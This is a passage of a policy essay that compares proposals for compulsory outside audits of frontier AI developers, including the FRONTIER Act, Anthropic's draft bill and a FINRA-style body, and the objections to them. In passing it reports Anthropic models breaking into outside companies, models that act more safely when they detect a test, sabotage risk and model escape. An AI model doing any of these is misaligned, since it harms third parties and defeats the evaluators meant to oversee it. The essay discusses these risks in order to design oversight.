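The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. A frontier developer counts as "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to undergo an annual audit of its compliance with its own framework, send the report to the Commerce Department, the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of states that had opted in, and publish a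 redacted version.

A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time. It would assess whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough and whether the company followed them. Under the bill, they would be good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. That is a much broader judgement than the one METR made in its ten-day evaluation of Opus 5.5.

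The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also gives IVOs a reason to be careful. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified failed to meet the standard. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

If an IVO concluded that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The threshold is a present or impending risk of the model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making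 a new finding. The developer could challenge either order, and the Secretary would have to justify it.

The IVO could warn of a danger but could not itself stop the model. Developers would not need Commerce's consent before an ordinary release, so the Secretary's power would be narrower than a drug regulator's. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but asked for the government to have ways to push companies to fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

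The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill has three sponsors from each party and was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. In September OpenAI supported the requirement for an independent assessment, but not the whole bill, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The original version would have prevented states from imposing new duties on audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named the Illinois act as one of the laws it targeted. On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary under which more protective state laws would survive, but she had not released the full text ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reported.

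Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped to pass his summer AI bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The article mainly describes $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing body, so he may have meant a different proposal. Any bill that misses the deadline will have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that the shape of AI legislation was still unclear. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for rules on frontier developers but expects divided government to make their scope and timing hard to predict.

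### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing its own draft bill to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would pay outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, and the fee could not depend on the assessment's outcome. Evaluators would periodically assess the company and its models, and would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell Commerce about any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model.

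The draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some places and weaker in others. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, in comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, said it does better at keeping auditors in place continuously and giving them access to information. He objected that it does not require the government to license auditors. Licensing lets the government reject or remove an auditor that lacks independence. Bullock expects that without it, auditors will compete by offering developers the cheapest and least demanding audit.

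Anthropic's proposal would also make it harder for the government to act on an evaluator's warning. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an order and defend it afterwards, whereas Anthropic would require the department to persuade a judge first. Nathan Calvin complained that Commerce would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the harm, and that the judge would have to consider the cost to the developer.

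Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but that the standard for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. In the same reply, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for a lenient assessor, and planned to propose requirements for independent evaluators, so the draft may not be its final position. The draft is also one of several proposals, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another.

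### Public authorities that can stop a model

The federal government can already restrict some models. The News International reports that Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. Mowshowitz called this use of the power "terrible" and "ad hoc", and argued for a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court. In a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei said that since June he had publicly supported a government power to block releases.

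The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, and it can evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An expert's findings could support an order, but the Commission would have to issue it.

Courts may also be able to act. Eight US states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. A court would not need an IVO's certificate to grant that request, though evidence from outside evaluators could affect its decision. Calvin argues that Anthropic's draft would remove some of state courts' current power to issue such orders.

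### How an audit can act as a gate

An audit can hold back a release if a bad result makes going ahead too expensive. Liability is the most developed example of such an expense. Under SB 813, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI, so a court can treat it as evidence of care, but the developer can still lose. The abandoned presumption of reasonable care would have made certification far more valuable. Connecticut's approach appears to fall somewhere between these two rules.

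Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that applies for a certificate and fails to get one may create a record that an injured person could use against it. A company that expects to fail might therefore not apply. Illinois instead makes audits mandatory, and its attorney general could use the findings as a starting point for enforcement.

The FRONTIER Act would add larger penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day. IVOs would still have no legal veto, but the Act could give them some practical leverage. If a very large developer's IVO resigned and no other licensed body would take its place, the developer could be in breach of its duty to retain one and face these penalties.

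Insurers could become much stronger gatekeepers if the law required developers to carry liability insurance. AI Frontiers proposes this because insurers would risk their own capital on their judgement of a developer. An insurer could demand a clean evaluation before selling a policy, and a developer without a policy could not legally operate. None of the instruments in the table requires such insurance, so a rich developer can choose to bear the risk itself.

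Customers can set similar conditions without a new law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) advises businesses to ask their AI suppliers about safety testing and incident reporting, which the firm expects to influence future contracts. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for their own purchases, so a state could refuse to buy from a developer that lacks a satisfactory audit. Such conditions would affect models offered for sale but would have much less effect on those kept for internal use.

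Investors have a stake in everything an AI company does, including how it uses unreleased models. Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a US company submits before offering shares to the public, which must disclose material risks. A seriously adverse audit could well count as a material risk, and investors might then demand changes or pay less for the shares. They might also press for a quick release if a competitor was about to launch, so their influence will not always help the evaluator.

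## The case for making outside evaluation a legal duty

Before June 2026, Anthropic campaigned for disclosure laws, not for compulsory testing. Amodei explained the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had since shown that the risks were real, and that government should now treat frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration treats airplanes.

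That explains why a law might be due now, but not why it should involve outsiders. The argument for outsiders, which Amodei shares with some evaluators and with supporters of the audit bills, has four premises:

- Developers know far more about the dangers of their models than anyone else does.
- Competition rewards a developer for judging its own models optimistically.
- A developer can narrow or end voluntary access, and has most reason to do so when the findings are bad.
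- Only a legal duty reaches a developer that does not want an evaluation.

If all this is true, the public cannot rely on developers' own accounts or on the evaluators they invite, and the law should require developers to accept outside evaluation. This conclusion also assumes that compulsory evaluation would be good, which is much less certain.

### What the public cannot see

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of that summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This claim is a little strong for the attack on Hugging Face, whose own security team noticed suspicious activity and could have disclosed it. Anthropic's incidents support the claim better. Its models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet,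 and Anthropic found out only months later, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check its records. An annual auditor might have missed these incidents too, unless the audit included searching the logs.

Making developers publish more would not fully close the gap, because some of the relevant facts are trade secrets or would help attackers. Apollo Research suggests that an independent third party could review the sensitive material and report only its conclusion, giving the public a checked claim without revealing the developer's secrets. Apollo also warns that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave more safely during tests. A model capable of deception could then look harmless to an evaluator who sees only its answers. Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access than ordinary customers have.

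Under AVERI's approach, auditors examine the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Patricia Paskov, AVERI's director of standards, described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a developer decides on a release. An auditor of the company's practices could tell whether that cycle took place, which someone who tests only the finished model cannot do. The paper's contributors come from METR, Apollo, Transluce and Fathom, as well as the AI Underwriting Company and the product-safety firm UL Solutions. The paper says that contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it, so the long list shows wide interest in auditing more than agreement on a law.

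### Competition and the unwilling developer

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns of a commercial "race to the bottom". Even if nobody lies, staff under pressure to ship may settle on the more convenient reading of an ambiguous result. METR complained that Anthropic had made this kind of error by counting a missing survey answer as a negative one, although nothing shows that competition caused it.

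Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also encourage companies to adopt a rival's practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Altman's pledge on embedded evaluators, made the same day as Anthropic's, looks like an example. But the terms OpenAI agreed in November were narrower than its pledge, which suggests that companies may quickly match a rival's promise without matching the practice.

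Voluntary access also depends on who runs the company. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a safety regime that depends on who is chief executive is no safety regime. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, similarly believes that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

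There is little evidence that developers withdraw access when findings are bad, and the claim currently rests more on their incentives than on their conduct. None of the evaluations described so far ended with a developer shutting out an evaluator over an unwelcome result. There is stronger evidence that developers bargain over terms beforehand. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

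A stronger argument is that a legal duty would cover unwilling developers. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and in the same essay called on governments to require them at other frontier companies, because one company's promise doesn't bind the others. Apollo has a more practical reason for wanting wide coverage. Detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and a specialist evaluator can gather those skills in one place and use them at several developers. Apollo says this works only if such assessments become the norm rather than a one-off arrangement with a cooperative developer.

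A legal duty in the United States would not bind a developer in China. Amodei therefore also proposes tighter export controls, which he says would protect the US lead and give American companies room to be careful. He concedes that laws take time. In remarks quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he urges companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime and expects embedded evaluators to make compliance easier to verify.

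### Whether a duty makes evaluators more independent

Evaluators currently need a company's goodwill to get access, and one that publishes a damaging report may not be invited back. NPR described the result as a lopsided power dynamic, which evaluators have to handle without a uniform set of rules. A legal duty would strengthen evaluators' bargaining position, because a developer could no longer respond to a demanding evaluator by going without one. If every qualified evaluator refused to sign a restrictive contract, the developer would be breaking the law.

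This works only as long as the developer has few alternatives. Under the Illinois act, for instance, the company chooses its auditor, so a strict auditor can lose the work to a lenient one. The auditor therefore still needs the company's goodwill to win the contract, even though it no longer needs it to get access. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so a good one might have leverage at first, but that would shrink as the new law drew more firms into the market.

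*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. As a listed company, Enron was legally required to have an auditor, but that requirement did not make Andersen independent. The paper proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. It suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading developer at the time. A legal duty combined with such a fund would do far more for independence than a duty alone, because developers would no longer pick their own assessors.

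### Publication or permission

The four premises support a legal duty to let outsiders evaluate frontier AI and report what they find. They do not show that a bad report should stop a developer from going ahead, and supporters of the duty disagree about whether it should.

Freedman and Hadfield want licensed verifiers to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. They hope a good result will eventually become a trusted signal, like a clean financial audit, and give insurers a basis for covering AI risk. They also compare AI models with aircraft and new drugs, which need a regulator's consent. The FRONTIER Act, which they support, would not require such consent for AI models.

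Hatheway thinks review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She was responding in May to reports of a White House plan to let officials see new models before release, but not necessarily block them. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, argued in an Al Bayan column that government examiners should work inside AI companies and, like bank supervisors, be able to force them to correct faults. The examiners would also run stress tests using scenarios the company had not seen. In these tests, the company would have to prove that its staff could override an AI system or shut it down.

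Amodei has changed his position. In June he proposed mandatory outside testing, by a government agency or authorised private bodies, for models above a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring about the other three sooner. The government could block a release only because of these risks, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

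In November he extended his proposed controls to developers' internal work. InfoCom reports that he now wants risk assessments to cover internal training and use, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model helps to improve future ones. His plan would let the authorities block training, as well as deployment, if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. These additions matter because a condition on release would not cover models that a developer keeps for its own research.

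Some legislators consider all of this too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Someone would still have to decide which systems the ban covered, so it might not remove the need for evaluators.

### What developers endorse and what others ask for

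Developers support outside evaluation more readily than they support a strict law on it. Altman's pledge on embedded evaluators, for instance, was a promise about OpenAI's own conduct. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", to complement internal safety work but not replace it. Its account does not cover assessments of regulatory compliance.

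Anthropic's draft bill asks for less than Amodei's essays do. According to Baker Botts, the draft would let the government block a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth risk Amodei listed in June, would not be sufficient grounds on its own. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, whereas Amodei wrote in November that federal law should mainly set a minimum. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduced, Cimino said the ideas on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. He also promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. His explanation could account for why the draft has no waiting period, but not for why it omits automated research.

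Anthropic's own trial of a waiting period will last 14 days, far less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The shorter trial fits his argument, since a company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up, though it could also be called inconsistent.

Evaluators and researchers have asked for more specific protections. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. In an open letter described by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. Most of these requests concern what happens when an evaluator and a developer are in conflict, which general endorsements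 of evaluation don't settle.

### Competent auditors and the right facts

A law that requires audits does not guarantee good ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. The Forum represents the companies that would be audited, but Hatheway, who favours stronger oversight, makes a similar point. She writes that most of the researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the developers, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

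The auditor may also see too little, or the wrong material. Even METR's team at Anthropic cannot see the models' architecture, and a company forced to admit auditors could show them much less and still comply with a loosely written law. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He points to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for California's SB 53. An auditor who examined only that document might learn little about how the company actually makes decisions.

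Freedman and Hadfield reply that the talent already exists, at METR, Apollo, SecureBio, security companies and the big audit firms, but that no system requires and rewards independent work. This seems too optimistic in the short run, since METR struggles to hire even at very high salaries. But the first laws would not need many auditors, and a handful of good teams might be enough to start with. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or who spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

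Koivula and Tlaie use the history of boiler inspection to argue for starting early. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery killed a person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and it grew into the inspection system known as TÜV. This history is good evidence that inspectors can build expertise by inspecting, but weaker evidence for making inspection compulsory, because boiler owners started the association themselves.

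Supporters would write auditors' rights of access into the law and add embedded evaluators. Amodei says such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. Companies would then find it harder to satisfy an auditor with a well-written document, provided the law also specified what the evaluators could see and whom they could question.

Supporters can also argue that voluntary evaluation has the same shortage of experts and the same limits on access, and that the developer can refuse it. So even a mediocre duty would be an improvement, unless people trusted its results too much. That could happen, since some people mistook ARC's informal tests of GPT-4 for an audit. Amodei's proposal would reduce one incentive to seek an easy pass, because a company that complied with the new rules would remain liable for harm it caused through lack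 of reasonable care. But an easy pass could still mislead customers and investors.

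## The case that a mandate would slow releases and protect the largest companies

Some critics worry less that audits would be too easy than that they would be slow and expensive. The most prominent is David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs his council of science and technology advisers. Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors. He argues that requiring approval would create a queue, that the fixed cost of audits would burden small firms more than large ones, and that the leading developers' plan to slow down together would need relief from antitrust law. These claims apply to different policies.

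### The queue

Much of the argument concerns FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. This private body oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. Under the plan described in *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the leading AI companies would fund the body, and its board would include independent experts. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, they could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States.

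Sacks initially said the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation, but by August he had turned against it. In remarks reproduced by the website Freedom Bunker, he called the "self" in self-regulation a "total fig leaf" for a new agency that would test and approve models before release. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices where Americans wait for driving licences, and predicted that models would be held up in a queue for testing while China pulled ahead.

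Delaying a frontier model's release is costly. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* explains that developers recover a large part of the training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A developer that waits while its rivals sell loses part of that period. If every developer waits the same 30 days, the loss is smaller, because competing and successor models also arrive later. A queue is worse than a fixed wait, because developers at the back lose sales to those at the front.

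Whether a queue forms depends on how many testers there are. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a single team spent ten business days on each model, the time METR had with Claude Opus 5.5, it would need eight weeks to test what one company released in about five. More teams could clear the backlog, but qualified people are scarce. Sacks's prediction is therefore plausible for a system that tests every frontier model before release.

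Sacks's objection does not fit a required audit that runs on its own timetable. The Illinois audit is annual, and no launch has to wait for it. The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model in an emergency but would not require government consent for an ordinary release. The objection applies much better to Amodei's plan for a federal agency that, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports, could block a release from the agency's first day.

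Sacks expects the milder arrangements to turn into approval requirements. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports his warning that lawmakers could later write voluntary standards and testing into law. This is a reasonable reading of Hassabis's plan, since Hassabis openly proposes moving from voluntary to compulsory testing.

Frazier (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a more careful version of the argument in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. In 1975, after self-regulation had fallen short, Congress made many more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions subject to SEC approval or review. Frazier expects an AI body to face the same pressure toward closer government supervision, partly for constitutional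 reasons. Congress generally cannot give a private body coercive power without public supervision, and close supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. A federal appeals court has found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

This history shows a private regulator coming under tighter federal control, but it is weaker evidence that an annual audit would become a condition of release. Frazier also accepts that frontier AI carries real risks. He proposes several specialised private evaluators, each supervised by the federal agency for its field, but only the government could block a model. Congress would set deadlines for agency reviews and decide whether developers could release a model under interim safeguards while appealing. Deadlines would help with the queue,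 but they would also lead to rushed tests if there were too few testers.

Sacks also fears that officials would misuse approval power. In November he predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department and refuse to approve models until developers dealt with "disinformation" and dissenting views. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) notes that Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for an agency that could block releases, although he presented it as a safety agency. Senators negotiating a bipartisan bill want companies to be able to challenge a block in federal court. Court challenges would make political misuse harder but could add to the delay.

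The harm from delay also depends on how close China is. Sacks told Fox Business in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so every month counted. A 30-day hold would equal between a ninth and a sixth of that lead. If the same hold applied to every release, the whole schedule would move back by 30 days in total, but a growing queue would add more delay with each model.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. One way they follow is by training their models on the outputs of American ones. If American companies held back releases, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so ChinaTalk thinks the real gap would probably remain. The estimate depends on how much Chinese progress comes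 from American work, which is hard to measure. ChinaTalk also accepts that American companies would lose some revenue by holding back releases.

### Fixed audit costs

The conservative commentator Erick Erickson argued in a Townhall column that audits are fixed costs, which a large company can absorb easily and a start-up cannot. He disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had written nearly all of the column. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg making a similar point about internet regulation in 2018, when he said that a company as large as Facebook had the resources to comply with more rules, while a smaller one might struggle.

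Suppose an annual audit costs $2 million whatever the size of the company. The figure is invented, since the Illinois audits have not begun, and real prices may be very different.

| Annual revenue | Audit cost (illustrative) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 million | 10% |
| $500 million | $2 million | 0.4% |
| $40 billion | $2 million | 0.005% |

As a share of revenue, the smallest firm pays 2,000 times as much as the largest. The true difference would probably be smaller, because a company with more models and more staff takes longer to audit. But Erickson is right that smaller firms would pay a larger share of their revenue.

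One reply is to exempt small firms. Under the Illinois act, the $20 million firm would pay nothing, and the $500 million firm would have to earn slightly more before the duty applied. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting firms with low revenue or low spending on training. Under both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, a company below the size threshold avoids the audit altogether, contrary to Erickson's column, which treats a threshold as a requirement that Anthropic could meet and start-ups could not.

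Revenue can still be a poor measure of a company's size. The FRONTIER Act would cover a developer with $20 million in annual revenue if it had also spent $1 billion on AI over three years. The illustrative audit would cost that company 10% of its annual revenue but only 0.6% of its average annual spending on AI. For a start-up living on investors' money, AI spending is a better guide to whether it can afford the audit.

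Kahn responds to the wider worry by noting that food-safety rules may be easier for big chains, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is loose, because opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars of computing power. But that difference also weakens the case against audits, since a few million dollars for audits would add little to what frontier training already costs.

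Exemptions may not last, because a legislature can lower a threshold, and even a fixed threshold can cover more companies over time. As computing gets cheaper, for example, more developers will be able to train models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A statute could require a new vote before anyone lowered its threshold, but a later legislature could still hold that vote.

Exemptions also don't address who writes the rules. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, raised this objection to Amodei's November essay. He argued that rules aimed only at labs that can afford large legal teams let those labs write the rules and keep others out. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of Sacks's podcast, reports that he thinks FINRA has already had this effect in finance, mainly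 protecting the interests of big banks and blocking competition from start-ups.

The published complaints about FINRA are mostly about leniency. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's criticism that FINRA favours the brokerages that fund it, and a former enforcement chief's remark that some large brokerages find fines cheaper than compliance. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA had labelled no firm "restricted" in the first year it could do so, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. A regulator could be lenient with large firms and still burden small ones, but these complaints do not prove that FINRA burdens small firms.

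Open-weight developers have a different problem. Erickson names Meta as the competitor most exposed to federal approval because of its open models. Sacks explains that nobody can centrally monitor, roll back or withdraw an open model after its release. A standard written for closed models might require developers to do those things. The price of an audit can't be the reason for Meta's exposure, since it made more than $60 billion in profit last year, and an exemption for small firms would not help a large open-weight developer.

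Evaluators can still examine open-weight models before release, as METR partly did when it reviewed OpenAI's worst-case tests on gpt-oss. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their specific risks, but that does not settle what a developer would have to prove about a model that anyone can later modify.

### Joint pacing and antitrust law

Sacks answered Amodei's first pacing essay the day after it appeared. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that their companies have a duopoly at the frontier and need nobody's permission, so they should stop pretending the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to letting METR, which he considers tied to Anthropic's investors and staff, police their competitors.

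The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to slow down could amount to an agreement to limit output. Amodei wrote in his September essay that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the companies' discussions. Erickson considers this the strongest evidence for Sacks's charge. But a company could make the same request either to get official cover for a cartel or to stay within the law.

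Sacks's post concludes that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for the companies to agree not to build it, but antitrust lawyers would examine such an agreement between two dominant competitors. Sacks is right that a company needs no permission to slow down on its own, but one that does so may lose ground. Since his post, Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google was meanwhile releasing its Gemini 4 models.

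A required audit needs no antitrust relief, because each developer deals with its own auditor and makes no agreement with its rivals. A waiting period set by law would not need it either. The charge that companies are forming a cartel therefore applies to voluntary agreements between them on how fast to move, not to required audits, even though embedded evaluators might check whether companies were keeping those agreements.

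Congress could allow such agreements within narrow limits. The law might cover safety tests, incident reports and temporary limits on dangerous research, expire after a fixed period, and require a government official to supervise. Talks about prices, customers or ordinary product plans would remain illegal. Agreements about release timing would still be difficult, because companies that agree to hold back a type of model for 60 days also agree not to compete with it during that time. The companies might also choose safety conditions that suit their own closed models, so the supervisor would need to hear from open-weight developers and smaller rivals.

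### Existing law, liability and competition

Sacks would rely on lawsuits, customers and open technical standards. He argues that developers already face huge product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. He wants companies to coordinate on safety through published papers, conferences and standards that outsiders can challenge. Another Townhall article calls for enforcing existing laws on fraud, price fixing, discrimination and privacy, and adapting them as new harms emerge. Erickson favors liability because it grows with the harm a product does, so a small firm with a harmless product doesn't have to pay a fixed fee.

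These critics also suspect that approval would replace liability. An early version of California's SB 813 gave them some reason to, because it included a presumption of reasonable care. The final law dropped that presumption, and Amodei's June plan would keep developers liable. An audit could also support a lawsuit by producing evidence that an injured person could not otherwise obtain.

Liability alone has two weaknesses in this field. Courts usually award damages only after someone has suffered harm and traced it to the developer, and the developer may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. Competition pushes developers to fix only the failures that customers know about. Sacks says the Hugging Face attack made reliability good business for OpenAI and Anthropic, which is plausible, but customers could react because the attack became public. They can't react to a failure in an internal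 model if the developer hasn't disclosed it or even noticed it.

Existing law can also be less predictable than a new statute. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) objects to governing AI through laws written for other purposes. It cites June's export controls on Anthropic's models and reports that the White House pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning of the export controls and no specifics, according to Freedom Bunker, yet Sacks made the administration's case the next day. For a developer worried about unpredictable delay, such sudden restrictions could be worse than a review with a published deadline.

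## The case against relying on evaluators to decide what is safe

Sacks fears that outside evaluation would hold AI companies back too much, but some people worried about catastrophe have almost the opposite complaint. An adviser to ControlAI, a group that lobbies lawmakers about the extinction risk from superintelligent AI, argues that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because companies carry on until an outsider shows that a model is dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. She wants outsiders to focus on gathering and publishing evidence.

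### Who has to prove what

Leading AI experts warned in 2023 that the technology could cause human extinction, but they disagree widely about how likely that is, when it might happen and how to make advanced systems safe. The ControlAI adviser concludes from this that, before continuing, a company should have to prove beyond a shadow of doubt that its work will not kill everyone. Evaluators instead assume that development may continue until someone demonstrates that a specific system has dangerous capabilities.

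The choice of rule matters only when the evidence is unclear.

| What the evidence shows | If outsiders must prove danger | If the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | Stop | Stop |
| Nobody can tell | Continue | Stop |
| The model is safe | Continue | Continue |

The result in the middle row is common for frontier models. For example, METR could not produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

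The proposed laws mostly keep the present default. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer with unproven safeguards might face fines but could carry on unless the government found an imminent catastrophic risk.

Other industries do ask companies to prove safety. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software write safety cases, which are structured arguments that identify the hazards and back falsifiable claims about them with evidence. Some AI researchers want frontier developers to do the same. Anthropic's risk reports already come fairly close. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. The difference is that Anthropic could keep using and selling the models whether or not its argument convinced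 anyone.

### Someone still has to judge the proof

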